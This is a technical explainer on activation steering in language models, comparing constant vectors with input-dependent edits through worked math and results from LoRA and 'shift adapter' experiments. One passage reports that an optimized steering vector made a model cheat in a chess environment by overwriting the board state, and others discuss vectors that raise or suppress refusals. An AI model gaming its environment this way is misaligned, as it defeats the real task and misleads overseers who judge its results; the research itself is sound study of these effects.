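# When Steering a Language Model Needs More Than a Constant Vector

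## Activations, steering vectors and the interventions compared

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while the model runs by editing some of the intermediate numbers it computes between prompt and answer. This takes a few extra lines of code and leaves the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, unchanged. Researchers have used it to make chat models more or less likely to refuse requests, flatter the user or take on a persona.

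The simplest edit adds the same list of numbers whatever the user typed. Other edits compute the change from the model's current state. For example, a rule may switch the edit on for some prompts only, or a small trained network may work out a different change for every token. These edits take more work to build and can go wrong in more ways. Someone who wants a model to refuse only certain requests, reverse its stance on a question or swap one persona for another therefore has to decide how complex the edit needs to be. A constant edit can sometimes produce behavior that varies with the prompt, because the frozen model may already compute the variation by itself. This is possible because of how a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, passes information along.

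### How a transformer passes activations along

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. This list is the token's activation, or hidden state, written h. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer, which was built for translation and had a width of 512. Current models have widths in the thousands, and the counts below use d = 4,096.

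The activation then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP), and each part computes something from h and adds the result back to h. So h is the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Whatever enters the sum stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so an edit at one layer can still affect the activation at the end of the stack, where a matrix converts the final token's activation into a score for every possible next token.

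The feed-forward network processes each token separately, while attention moves information between tokens. Attention multiplies each token's h by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the model takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each token up to and including i (multiplying entry by entry, then summing). It scales the results and turns them into weights that add up to one, which determine how much information comes from each token. It then uses these weights to sum the values, which contain the information to be copied, multiplies the sum by one more matrix, and adds the result to token i's activation. Each layer runs many of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel.

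Now add one constant vector v to the activation of every token just before an attention head. Leaving aside normalization and the encoding of word order, the score between tokens i and j was (Qhᵢ)·(Khⱼ), with Q and K the query and key matrices. It becomes

(Qhᵢ)·(Khⱼ) + (Qv)·(Khⱼ) + terms that are the same for every j.

The terms that are the same for every j drop out, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. The middle term remains because it depends on hⱼ. The constant vector shifts attention toward tokens whose keys align with Qv, and those tokens vary with the prompt. The same vector can therefore make the model retrieve different information from different prompts. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, make the general point that a constant parameter can have a varying effect, because the later layers process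 it together with an activation that varies.

### Where the edit goes in

*ReFT* (2024), which introduced a widely used family of trained edits, defines an intervention by the function that changes the activation and the token positions and layer where it acts.

Even within one layer there are several places to put it. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare editing before the feed-forward network, after it, and after the whole block, once the network's output has rejoined the old activation that bypassed it. In a Llama model, they found, the feed-forward output made up only 40–70% of the magnitude of the block's output, so an edit to that output alone misses a good deal of what flows on. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, edit a layer's full output for a related reason: no information can then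 get around the edit. From here on, h means the activation at that spot unless the text says otherwise. (Some methods work elsewhere. *IDEEA* (2026), for instance, edits a handful of attention heads scattered over several layers.)

The choice of tokens also matters. Some researchers add their vector only to the tokens that the model generates, and others add it to every token. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds it only to a few tokens of the prompt. This can work because the model stores the prompt's keys and values and uses them when processing every later token.

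### Extracting a vector from two sets of prompts

Suppose the aim is more sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whatever they say. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, started from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one sycophantic and one not. They ran the model twice on each question, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer at the end and once with the other letter, and recorded the activation at that letter. Then they subtracted the second recording from the first and averaged over all the questions:

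v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻) = (average of h⁺) − (average of h⁻).

The right-hand side is the usual difference of means, which can be computed from two unpaired sets of activations. Pairing still helps because the two runs in a pair contain the same question, and most of what they share cancels in the subtraction.

In a toy example with d = 3, if the activations with the behavior are (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), their mean is (3, 1, 1). If those without it are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2), their mean is (1, 2, 1). The steering vector v is the difference, (2, −1, 0). Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α is the chosen steering strength. With α = 2, an activation of (0, 5, 1) becomes (4, 3, 1).

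Panickssery and colleagues added their vector at a single layer, to every token after the user's prompt. In one example, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. Steering a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at layer 13 with α = 2 produced a reply calling this a great idea, while α = −2 produced one that politely declined to recommend the diet. Larger strengths made the text worse, so users have to search for a workable α, usually by generating answers at several values and grading them. Strengths from different papers are hard to compare because some authors first rescale v to length one.

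The recipe has changed mostly in how researchers get their prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes a newer pipeline in which a language model writes P pairs of contrasting prompts from a definition of the trait, and the experimenter combines each pair with Q questions, giving P × Q differences per layer. Many researchers read the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. All these choices affect v, because it captures whatever separated the two sets of prompts at the recorded position, including things nobody meant to vary.

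*Representation Surgery* (2024) gives a theoretical argument for using the difference of means. It considers affine edits, which multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant. Among the edits that bring the mean of one class onto the mean of the other, the one that changes the activations least in squared distance simply adds the difference of the two means, so the matrix is unnecessary. However, matching average activations doesn't guarantee the behavior on any given prompt.

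### Training a vector instead

A trained vector starts from examples of the wanted answers. The experimenter freezes the model, inserts h + v at the chosen layer, and adjusts v by gradient descent until the model assigns high probability to those answers. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, includes this as the "supervised steering vector". At run time it works like an extracted vector, adding the same d numbers to h for every input. Extraction chooses v to separate two sets of recordings, but training optimizes v for its effect on the output after all the later layers have processed it, so a trained vector may succeed where an extracted one fails.

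Training can also set the strength α. Earlier work trained only the direction v and then searched for α, which meant sampling hundreds of answers for each vector. Bao and colleagues train α and v together. Although only the product αv affects the model, treating the two separately helps the experimenter choose their initial values and learning rates. In their analysis, α starts on the scale of √d and the entries of v on the scale of 1/√d, where d is the model's width, and the learning rates follow the same proportions. At width 4,096, the initial scales are 64 and 1/64, each multiplied by a constant that is tuned once for each layer of a model.

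### The families in one notation

Every edit in the comparison replaces h with h plus some change. What differs is how the change comes about.

| Family | Edited activation | Numbers to store per layer | At width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | h + v | d | 4,096 |
| Fixed direction, computed strength | h + a(h)v, with a(h) = w·h + w₀ | 2d + 1 | 8,193 |
| Gated offset | h + g(h)v, with g(h) = 1 if w·h + w₀ > 0, otherwise 0 | 2d + 1 | 8,193 |
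| Low-rank update | h + U(Wh + c) | 2rd + r | 32,772 for r = 4 |
| Learned map | h + f(h), for example f(h) = W₂φ(W₁h) | 2md | 2,097,152 for m = 256 |
| Affine map | Ah + b | d² + d | 16,781,312 |

In a constant offset, v already includes its strength. The next row keeps the direction v but sets the strength with a linear readout, a weighted sum of the activation's entries. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) uses this form and calls w, together with w₀, the "sensing vector"; when w is zero, the strength is fixed. A gate turns the offset on or off. The count in the table is for the simplest case, but a gate can also output a number between 0 and 1 or use a nonlinear rule.

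In the low-rank update, W reduces the d entries of h to r numbers, c shifts them, and U turns them into a change along r directions. For r = 4, this takes two matrices of 4 × 4,096 entries each, plus the four entries of c. LoReFT, the main method in *ReFT*, has the same number of entries but requires its r directions to be perpendicular. The learned map f can be any trained network. The table shows the form given by Adila and colleagues, where φ is a nonlinear function applied to m intermediate numbers.

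An affine map, Ah + b, multiplies the activation h by a full matrix A and adds a constant vector b. Erasing a direction u, a common edit, is purely linear. It adds no constant and sets the component of h along u to zero. Marshall and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary choice, since typical activations often lie far from the origin. Their affine version sets the component to its average on examples without the behavior, and can then add a chosen amount of u. This edit needs only u and a single number. The 16.8 million parameters in the table are for an unrestricted matrix, and particular affine edits can need far fewer.

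More parameters usually require more examples. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a toy experiment by Krasheninnikov and Krueger in which steering functions with more parameters had a higher maximum performance but needed more data.

Steering vectors are usually compared with LoRA and prompting. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix M and trains a low-rank matrix BA to add to it, so the change it makes, BAh, depends on h. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a steering vector as a change to a layer's constant term and LoRA as a change to its matrix. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gröger and colleagues count about 0.04 million parameters for one trained vector per layer and 9.2 million for a rank-8 LoRA on every linear projection. Prompting puts the instruction in the input and needs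 no access to activations. On Wu and colleagues' benchmark, it steered better than every other method, with fine-tuning next, so a steering result without a prompting baseline is hard to interpret.

### What "state-dependent" can mean

An intervention is state-dependent if the change it makes depends on the current activation or input. Researchers use the term, or near-synonyms such as "adaptive" and "contextual", for edits that vary in quite different ways.

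An edit can vary by prompt. The code computes a gate or a strength once, for example from the last token of the prompt, and uses it for the whole answer. The direction can also vary. *IDEEA* stores several directions and picks one by comparing the last token's activation with clusters of earlier activations.

An edit can also vary by token. Hsu and colleagues recompute the strength at each token, which lets them steer one field of a generated record toward positive sentiment and another toward negative. But recomputing creates feedback. Once the model has written a few steered words, later activations reflect those words, so the readout depends on the effects of earlier edits.

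Using a different vector at each layer, v₁ at the first, v₂ at the second and so on, is still adding a constant offset, because every prompt receives the same set of vectors. Gröger and colleagues' trained vectors are an example. A fixed schedule of positions, such as "prompt tokens only", also keeps the offset constant. Variation by layer makes an intervention state-dependent only when it depends on the activation, for example when each layer computes its own strength from its own h, as in Hsu and colleagues' method, or when a rule selects which layer to edit for each prompt.

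## Specifying which inputs should change

An instruction such as "make the bank's chatbot decline to give investment advice" leaves open what should happen when a customer asks what a share is. Cases like this often determine whether a constant offset is enough, so it helps to specify the edit before building anything. The specification needs a target set (the inputs on which the model's behavior should change), a keep set (the inputs on which it should stay the same) and the change wanted for each input.

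### Target set, keep set and wanted change

Researchers who correct facts in language models faced this problem early. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) called the inputs whose answers an edit should change in-scope and the rest out-of-scope, and pointed out that both sets contain hard cases. If someone edits a model to answer that Boris Johnson is the UK prime minister, rephrasings of the question are easy in-scope inputs. "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM" is a hard one because the model has to reason from the edit. Hard out-of-scope inputs resemble the edited question but should keep their old answers, as a question about the USS Sumner should after an edit about the USS Lawrence. Mitchell and colleagues found these inputs automatically by picking questions whose embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) were close to the edited question's.

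For the bank, a first draft might look like this:

| Customer's message | Set | Wanted change |
|---|---|---|
| "Should I buy shares in this company?" | Target | Decline |
| "My uncle says prices will crash. What would you do with €10,000?" | Target, hard | Decline |
| "How do I reset my password?" | Keep | None |
| "What is a share?" | Keep, hard | None |

Nobody has to write answers for the keep set, since the unedited model supplies them.

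Mitchell and colleagues' method uses separate components to control when an answer changes and how it changes. A small classifier estimates the probability that a new input falls within the scope of a stored edit. If the probability is at least 0.5, a second model answers using the edit; otherwise, the original model answers. In activation steering, a gate can control when the output changes and a vector can control how, and either can fail while the other works.

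The keep set should include much more than near misses. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) separates general abilities, such as fluency and benchmark performance, from properties closely related to the target, and examines whether those related properties also hold when the kind of input changes. For the bank, this means checking that the chatbot still writes well and still explains what a share is, including to a customer who asks in slang or in Spanish. An edit can damage abilities that the keep set omits. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested steering with differences of means and found that an edit could pass its suite of protected tests and still worsen results on WikiText-2, a text-prediction test, or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

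"Decline" and "none" also need numerical thresholds. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering methods, defines success in each context by a set of acceptable behaviors and minimum scores for whatever the edit should leave intact. The bank might accept an edit that makes the model decline at least 95% of target messages and at most 2% of the rest.

### Four kinds of edit

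Once we write down the changes we want, most edits fall into one of four kinds. The scores below could come from any measure of the behavior.

| Kind | Example | Wanted change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Same shift everywhere | Answer every prompt more formally | +3 on all inputs |
| Change for some inputs only | Decline investment advice, answer the rest | +3 on the target set, 0 on the keep set |
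| Exchange of two values | Support what the model now opposes, and the reverse | −2 becomes +2, and +2 becomes −2 |
| Arbitrary new rule | Answer each word with its partner from a secret list | No formula links old and new |

This classification depends on the wanted change, and outputs can be a misleading guide to it. Suppose a model should respond to every message by repeating its last word. The correct output is different for nearly every message, but the model can already find a last word and only has to start repeating it, so the task belongs with the uniform shifts. Gröger and colleagues included it among their "transformations", which apply a rule that the base model can already follow. Their "maps", a letter cipher and a lookup table, are arbitrary new rules. Pretraining doesn't determine the key or the table, so the model can learn them only from the adaptation data.

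### What a constant offset does to a linear readout

Take a linear readout at the edited layer, s(h) = w·h + w₀, and add a constant vector v to the activation:

s(h + v) = w·(h + v) + w₀ = s(h) + w·v.

The added amount, w·v, does not contain h, so it is the same for every input. For two inputs with activations h₁ and h₂,

s(h₁ + v) − s(h₂ + v) = s(h₁) − s(h₂).

The input that scored higher before the edit still scores higher afterwards, and by the same margin. Increasing the steering strength doesn't change this, and neither does adding a second vector at the same layer, because the sum of two constant vectors is another constant vector. This holds for every choice of w.

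A constant offset can still change the model's decisions on only some inputs if those decisions depend on whether a score passes a threshold. Suppose the model declines whenever the score is above zero, and two messages score −6 and −2. Adding 3 gives −3 and 1, so the model now declines only the second message. But as the offset increases, the inputs closest to the threshold always cross first, so no offset can make the model decline the first message and answer the second.

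An exchange of two values asks for a reversed order. Let u be a direction of length one, let s = u·h measure the model's support for a policy, and suppose it is −2 on a prompt about one policy and +2 on a prompt about another. Four simple edits give:

| Edit | Edited activation | −2 becomes | +2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 | h + 3u | 1 | 5 |
| Project out u | h − su | 0 | 0 |
| Set the component to 2 | h − su + 2u | +2 | +2 |
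| Reflect | h − 2su | +2 | −2 |

Each edit turns the old score s into a·s + b for some numbers a and b. The slope a is the wanted gap between two inputs' scores divided by their current gap. Addition always has a = 1, so a constant offset can't meet a specification that requires any other slope at this readout. Projection and setting have a = 0, which erases the gap, and reflection has a = −1. Changing the slope can take little compute, since all four edits move the activation only along u and need no full matrix.

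Marshall and colleagues compared adding a refusal vector in Llama 3 8B with setting the component along that vector to a fixed value. Unsteered, the model gave advice about changing careers and refused to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Adding the vector raised refusal from these different starting points, so the model's behavior depended on the prompt as well as the strength. When they set the component instead, the model answered both requests at the low setting and refused both at the high one. They note that addition may still be preferable for nudging the model while leaving the prompt some influence. Bao and colleagues, who train their vectors, found no essential difference between adding a vector and clamping the component to a constant. The two results are compatible because an experimenter may only need the scores for both inputs to be positive. In that case, scores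 of 1 and 5 from adding would work as well as scores of 2 and 2 from clamping.

The standard formula for reflecting an activation h along a vector c of any length is the Householder transformation, h − 2(c·h)c/(c·c), which leaves the activation's length unchanged. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) applies it to language models, but reflects only the activations on the unwanted side of a dividing plane and then adjusts their angle. Both groups therefore end up on the wanted side. Exchanging the groups requires reflecting both around their midpoint. If the two stances score 3 and 7, reflecting around 5 gives the intended 7 and 3, while reflecting around zero gives −3 and −7.

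### Changes that depend on one feature or two

Suppose the change should happen only when some feature is present, such as a request for investment advice, and that a linear readout w·h + w₀ equals 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Then the computed-strength edit of Hsu and colleagues, h + (w·h + w₀)v, adds all of v to the target set and nothing to the keep set. Apart from the constant term w₀v, the change comes from multiplying h by a rank-one matrix, which is a matrix whose output always lies along a single direction. The direction it detects, w, can be unrelated to the direction it adds, v. For example, w could detect questions about investments while v produces refusals. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly interprets LoRA as a sum of rank-one terms in which one matrix detects conditions and the other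 contains the directions to add.

Real readouts are never exactly 0 and 1. A keep-set message that scores 0.1 receives a tenth of the vector. A threshold gate prevents this by adding nothing to messages that score below the threshold, but it adds the whole vector to any keep-set message that scores above it.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) trains a full matrix Δ for the same kind of specification. The change Δh should be close to zero for benign prompts and close to a refusal vector r for malicious ones. *PatchBench* (2026) describes the training target for malicious prompts as one copy of r per prompt, so the intended change is the same for all of them. Benign prompts cannot always be protected exactly, because a matrix that sends certain activations to zero also sends all their weighted sums to zero. At width 4,096, a keep set with 4,096 linearly independent activations would force Δ to be zero everywhere,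 so the designer has to accept small changes to some benign prompts.

In the difference-of-means result in *Representation Surgery*, the best affine edit only adds a vector, but it changes the activations of one class and leaves the other class alone. Applying it therefore still requires first determining which class an activation belongs to, and with that step included, the edit is a gated offset.

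Combinations of features are harder. Suppose a model should correct users more firmly whenever their statement is false, and the two features it tracks are whether the underlying claim is false and whether the sentence contains "not".

| User's sentence | Underlying claim is false | Contains "not" | Wanted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oslo is in Norway." | No | No | 0 |
| "Oslo is in Chile." | Yes | No | 4 |
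| "Oslo is not in Norway." | No | Yes | 4 |
| "Oslo is not in Chile." | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The change should happen when exactly one feature is present, a condition called exclusive or (XOR). Suppose each feature, when present, adds its own fixed vector to the activation. Then the activations for "neither" and "both" have the same sum as the two activations for "exactly one". An affine function gives equal totals on two pairs with equal sums, so the wanted changes would have to satisfy 0 + 0 = 4 + 4, which rules out an affine map of any rank. The affine map with the smallest squared error adds 2 to all four sentences. This is a constant offset, so the millions of extra parameters in a full matrix don't reduce the error.

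A nonlinear gate solves the problem by counting the features with a linear readout, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 2, and adding the vector only when the count is between 0.5 and 1.5. The gate needs both thresholds. With only one, the two "exactly one" sentences would have to score above it and the other two at or below it, which is impossible because the two pairs have equal total scores. A small learned map also works. For example, 4·relu(c) − 8·relu(c − 1) gives 0, 4, 4 and 0, where c is the count and relu(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. An affine map also can't produce a change only when *both* features are present (0, 0, 0, 4), but a gate with a single threshold at 1.5 can.

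The proof assumes that the two features' contributions add. But a model may already compute whether the whole sentence is true and represent the result along a separate direction. A linear readout of that direction then identifies the target set, and a rank-one map suffices. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that XOR readouts are common in language models and offers an explanation based on a toy network. In that network, both a single feature and the XOR of two features were linearly readable, but the largest readout weight was 4 for the single feature and about 13 for the XOR. Ordinary readout training penalizes large weights, so it tends to favor the single feature.

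It is unclear how general this is. In the online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, one participant reported accuracies above 90% on two separate features in another model but at most 75% on their XOR. A readout for "at least one feature" gets three of the four cases right, so 75% is not evidence of an XOR direction. Anyone planning an edit of this kind can run the same check by training a linear readout on the combined condition, with equal numbers of all four cases, and seeing whether held-out accuracy is well above 75%.

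### Why the limit stops at the edited layer

The order-preservation argument applies to scores that are linear in the edited activation, but behavior also depends on how the frozen model's later, nonlinear layers process that activation.

A toy model with two numbers shows how much difference this makes. Let the activation be (s, t), where s is a stance between −2 and +2 and t is a switch that is normally 0. Suppose the later layers compute the final stance

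y = s − 2·relu(s + t − 2) + 2·relu(t − 2).

With t = 0, both relu terms are zero and y = s. Adding the constant vector (0, 4) to every activation makes the first relu term s + 2 and the second 2, so y = s − 2(s + 2) + 4 = −s. This swaps the final stances of −2 and +2, although a readout of s at the edited layer does not change. The swap is possible only because the frozen layers already contained a way to reverse a stance. If they had only passed s along, no constant vector would have worked.

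Only experiments can show whether a real model contains such a switch for a given behavior. One is plausible for stances, because models can often argue the opposite side when a user asks them to. According to Gröger and colleagues, adding the same small vector generally affects two inputs differently whenever the later layers have different slopes along that vector at the two activations. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), a single trained vector, always added at the same token position, produced a behavior that appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger. Attention makes this possible.

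*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions that distinguish very well between texts with and without a concept, but consistently suppress the concept when added to the model's activations. An edit can therefore raise the concept's score at the edited layer while reducing the behavior, so we can only tell whether an edit works by checking the model's output.

The limit does apply to the model's output when the edit is made after the last layer, where only normalization and one matrix remain. If we ignore normalization, the log-odds of "yes" over "no" as the next token are a linear function of h, so a constant offset shifts them by the same amount for every prompt.

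Steering may fail because adding a constant vector is too simple a function, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this as one hypothesis among several. The direction may also be entangled with other features, different prompts may need different strengths, or the geometry of the activations may change with the context.

### The best direction for a small edit

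Calculus gives a more precise picture of small edits. Take one prompt and one place to edit, and let g(h) be a smooth score for the behavior, such as the log-odds of a refusal, as the later layers compute it from h. The gradient ∇g(h) lists how fast g rises as each entry of h increases. In an appendix to the benchmark, Cai and colleagues show that for a direction v of length one and a dose α (their term for the steering strength is "dosage"),

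g(h + αv) − g(h) = α∇g(h)·v + error, with the error at most ½Mα².

M bounds how sharply g curves near h. To first order, the best direction is the gradient, rescaled to length one.

Usually the edit should also leave something else unchanged, such as fluency, which has its own gradient. Suppose the behavior's gradient is (3, 4) and the fluency gradient is (−1, 0), so that raising the first entry makes the text less fluent. Moving along (3, 4), rescaled to (0.6, 0.8), increases the behavior by 5 per unit of dose and lowers fluency by 0.6. Removing the part of (3, 4) that lies along the fluency gradient leaves (0, 4), which rescales to (0, 1). Moving in that direction increases the behavior by 4 per unit of dose and, to first order, doesn't change fluency. In general, removing this part multiplies the gain by the sine of the angle between the two gradients. At 30 degrees, half the gain remains.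 If the gradients lie along the same line, none remains, and no small edit at that place can change the behavior without affecting fluency.

The error bound grows with the square of the dose. With M = 2 and the gain of 4 above, the estimate is 0.4 ± 0.01 at a dose of 0.1 and 4 ± 1 at a dose of 1. At a dose of 4, the estimate and the possible error are both 16, so the formula no longer guarantees any gain. This is one reason to measure the effect at several doses instead of extrapolating from a small one.

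The same analysis allows a comparison with prompting. If an instruction's only effect were to move h by a distance of at most B, without reducing fluency to first order, then the best steering vector of length B would gain at least as much, to first order. But an instruction also adds tokens to the context, and every later layer can retrieve information from them through attention. Cai and colleagues calculate how large these extra contributions must be for the prompt to beat every vector of that length applied at that one place. They present this as a possible local mechanism and do not claim that it explains the gap they measured between steering and prompting.

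Everything so far concerns a single prompt. Another prompt has a different activation and may have a different gradient. If the two gradients have equal length and are perpendicular, the best compromise direction gives each prompt about 71% of the gain it would get from an edit of the same size along its own gradient. If they point in opposite directions, any small edit that raises the score on one prompt lowers it on the other.

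To exchange two values, an edit must raise the score on one prompt and lower it on the other. Some constant vector will do this, at least slightly, provided that neither gradient is zero and the two do not point in exactly the same direction. A linear readout at the edited layer has the same gradient, w, for every prompt, so a constant offset can never reverse the order of its scores. If the gradients differ only slightly, the vector may have to be long. With gradients (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), changing the scores by +1 and −1 requires the vector (0, 10). The possible error grows with the square of the vector's length, so it is a hundred times that of an edit of length one.

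Cai and colleagues state that their results apply only within a single context. They do not show that one vector can match the local optimum across a range of contexts, or bound the error of using one. They also warn that their single-context bound can become useless when an edit moves the activation far from where the gradient was measured, and that their analysis fits smooth scores such as log-odds better than a grader's verdict on a finished answer.

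With few prompts, a constant vector can look more capable than it is. If the gradients of n prompts are linearly independent, which is possible whenever n is no larger than the model's width, then for any pattern of changes on those prompts, some constant vector produces it to first order. A few hundred training examples can easily meet this condition in a model of width 4,096. Gröger and colleagues therefore test the vector on new inputs. If it also works there, they conclude that the model already had the capacity; if the gain appears only on the training items, they call it memorized.

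## Trying a single fixed vector first

A constant vector is the easiest edit to build and takes the least compute to run. In recent experiments, constant vectors reproduced most of what fine-tuning does on a wide range of tasks. Most of the successful vectors were trained. Extracted vectors often failed on the same behaviors, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that an edit has to depend on the input.

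### Splitting what fine-tuning changes

Suppose we fine-tune a model, run the old and new versions on the same input x, and subtract the old activation at some layer from the new one. The difference, F(x), is the change that fine-tuning makes for that input. Gröger and colleagues split it into two parts:

F(x) = m + e(x).

The shared component, m, is the average of F(x) over many inputs, so it is a constant vector. The input-specific component, e(x), is what remains of F(x) after subtracting m, and it averages to zero. For example, if the changes F(x) for two inputs are (4, 1) and (4, −1), then m is (4, 0) and the values of e(x) are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each change has a squared length of 17, and m accounts for 16 of that, or 94%.

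With LoRA, an experimenter can switch off either part while the model runs. If μ is the average of the activations h entering a weight matrix, LoRA's change to the matrix's output splits in two:

BAh = BAμ + BA(h − μ).

The term BAμ is the same for every input. Keeping only this term turns the LoRA into one constant vector per matrix, and subtracting it leaves the part that varies with the input.

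Gröger and colleagues ran both tests on 18 models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3.6-27B, after training separate rank-8 LoRAs for each of 26 benchmarks. Seventeen were tasks with labeled answers, such as commonsense questions, news topics and medical exam questions. The other nine were behaviors: four traits (answering in French, in bullet points, as a pirate or as a grumpy critic), three transformations (copying the input, copying it only when a condition holds, and returning its last word) and two maps (the letter cipher and the lookup table). Gains below are relative to the unadapted model.

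| Benchmarks | LoRA's gain kept with only the shared component | Gain kept without it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% |
| 2 maps | 74% | 26% |

On the tasks, the two columns add up to well over 100%, so the two parts are partly redundant. Two other ways of removing the shared component left even more of the gain, 84% and 75%. A constant is therefore enough for most of the gain on the tasks, but these results don't show that LoRA's gain depends on it. The dependence is clearer on the traits and maps, where most of the gain disappears without the constant.

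The geometry alone would have been poor evidence, because a LoRA with random weights gave a similar result. On the tasks, the changes made by a trained LoRA had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with their shared component (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), compared with 0.84 for the random one. This is probably because typical activations lie far from zero, so μ is long and almost any matrix turns it into a large constant.

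This test also differs from adding a constant offset to the residual stream. Many of the constants BAμ are added in the middle of a layer, for instance at the queries, and the rest of the layer processes them together with the input, so the layer's output can still change by a different amount for each prompt. To test a constant offset to the residual stream, Gröger and colleagues trained one directly.

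### Training one vector per layer

The "shift adapter" adds one trained vector to the output of each layer, the same for every input and every token. Its mean accuracy across the 17 tasks and 18 models was 0.746, compared with 0.745 for rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 for the unadapted model. Raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 changed its accuracy by only 0.003, so the extra flexibility hardly helped. Training all the weights for the same number of steps as LoRA gave an accuracy of 0.718.

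The two methods also fixed mostly the same mistakes. Of the base model's failures that one method corrected, the other typically corrected 82% too, compared with the 51% expected if each method's fixes were randomly distributed among those failures.

This is strong evidence for the kind of task tested, but most of these tasks ask the model to pick from a short list of answers. In about a third of the runs, LoRA gained less than 0.05, which leaves little room for the methods to differ. Some of the large gains may also come from learning which labels to use. On DBpedia, which asks for the topic of an article, the vectors raised accuracy from 0.511 to 0.985, but the base model could probably already recognize most of the topics. On CaseHOLD, a harder legal task, the vectors raised accuracy from 0.506 to 0.726, compared with 0.731 for LoRA.

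A fixed vector may also work for longer reasoning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer in four Qwen and Llama models, and compared the results with LoRA and full fine-tuning. Gröger and colleagues report that the vectors matched fully tuned models on mathematics benchmarks.

Anyone repeating this should search over learning rates before concluding that a fixed vector doesn't work. The best rate for the shift adapter varied by a factor of 1,000 across models and tasks, compared with 50 for LoRA, so a single default rate could easily make a workable vector look inadequate.

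### Why a fixed vector can return a different word each time

A model that returns the last word of its input must output "noon" for "We left at noon" and "asleep" for "The cat is asleep". The frozen model can already find the word because some attention heads copy words from the prompt.

The vector only has to trigger this copying, for example by shifting the final token's query toward keys that mark the end of the user's message. A copying head then attends to that position and retrieves the value there. Because the word comes from the prompt, the same vector works each time. In a comparison of steering methods, Gröger and colleagues found that their trained vectors returned exactly the right word 85% of the time and copied the whole input correctly 99% of the time.

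A constant vector can also start a long series of different actions. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) optimized a single vector to make Qwen3.6-27B cheat in a chess environment where it can win only by hacking the game. The steered model won 90.6% of its games, for example by overwriting the state of the board. The model could already hack without steering, and did so in 10.9% of episodes.

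Gröger and colleagues switched their LoRAs on either only while the model read the prompt or only while it wrote the answer. On six tasks and behaviors that require generated text, the LoRAs kept 83% of their gain when active only on the prompt and 12% when active only on the answer. A vector added only to generated tokens may therefore fail even though the same kind of vector would work on the prompt.

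A constant vector can trigger a capacity only after pretraining has built it, as intermediate versions of OLMo-2-7B show. Gröger and colleagues tried to make the model answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai. The table shows the number of systems for which most of the model's answers were in the intended one, with ranges over three training runs.

| Adaptation | After 9 billion tokens of pretraining | After 105 billion tokens |
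|---|---|---|
| Full rank-8 LoRA | 40–42 | 42 |
| LoRA's shared component only | 0 | 37–40 |
| Trained constant vectors | 7–8 | 38–41 |

At the earlier point, LoRA could already teach the model to write in nearly all of these scripts, but it needed both of its components. By the later point, a constant offset was almost enough. So the same behavior can require an input-dependent edit in one model and only a constant offset in another.

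The experiment also made the traits easier cases, because Gröger and colleagues generated the training answers for each trait by giving the same base model a system prompt that asked for it. The model could therefore already produce those answers when prompted. A behavior that no prompt can elicit is a harder case.

### Rules the frozen model does not contain

The lookup table assigns an unrelated word to each letter of the alphabet, and the model must respond with the word for the first letter of the input. After training on eight examples covering eight letters, a shift adapter correctly answered 28% of new prompts that began with one of those letters and 0.1% of those that began with any other. LoRA correctly answered 48% and 0%. Because the word assignments are arbitrary, neither method could infer the ones it had not seen.

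The results for traits and transformations were very different. With 32 training examples, the vectors achieved 83% of the gain they reached with 80 examples on traits, and 92% on transformations. Every test prompt was new, so simple memorization of the training answers can't explain these gains.

A constant vector can still store quite a lot. When Gröger and colleagues tried larger tables, the trained vectors gave 99 correct entries from a table of 100 and 216 from a table of 300, but only 115 from a table of 500. On tables of more than a few hundred entries, even the smallest LoRA did better than constant vectors. A rank-1 LoRA answered about 95% of the 500-entry table correctly.

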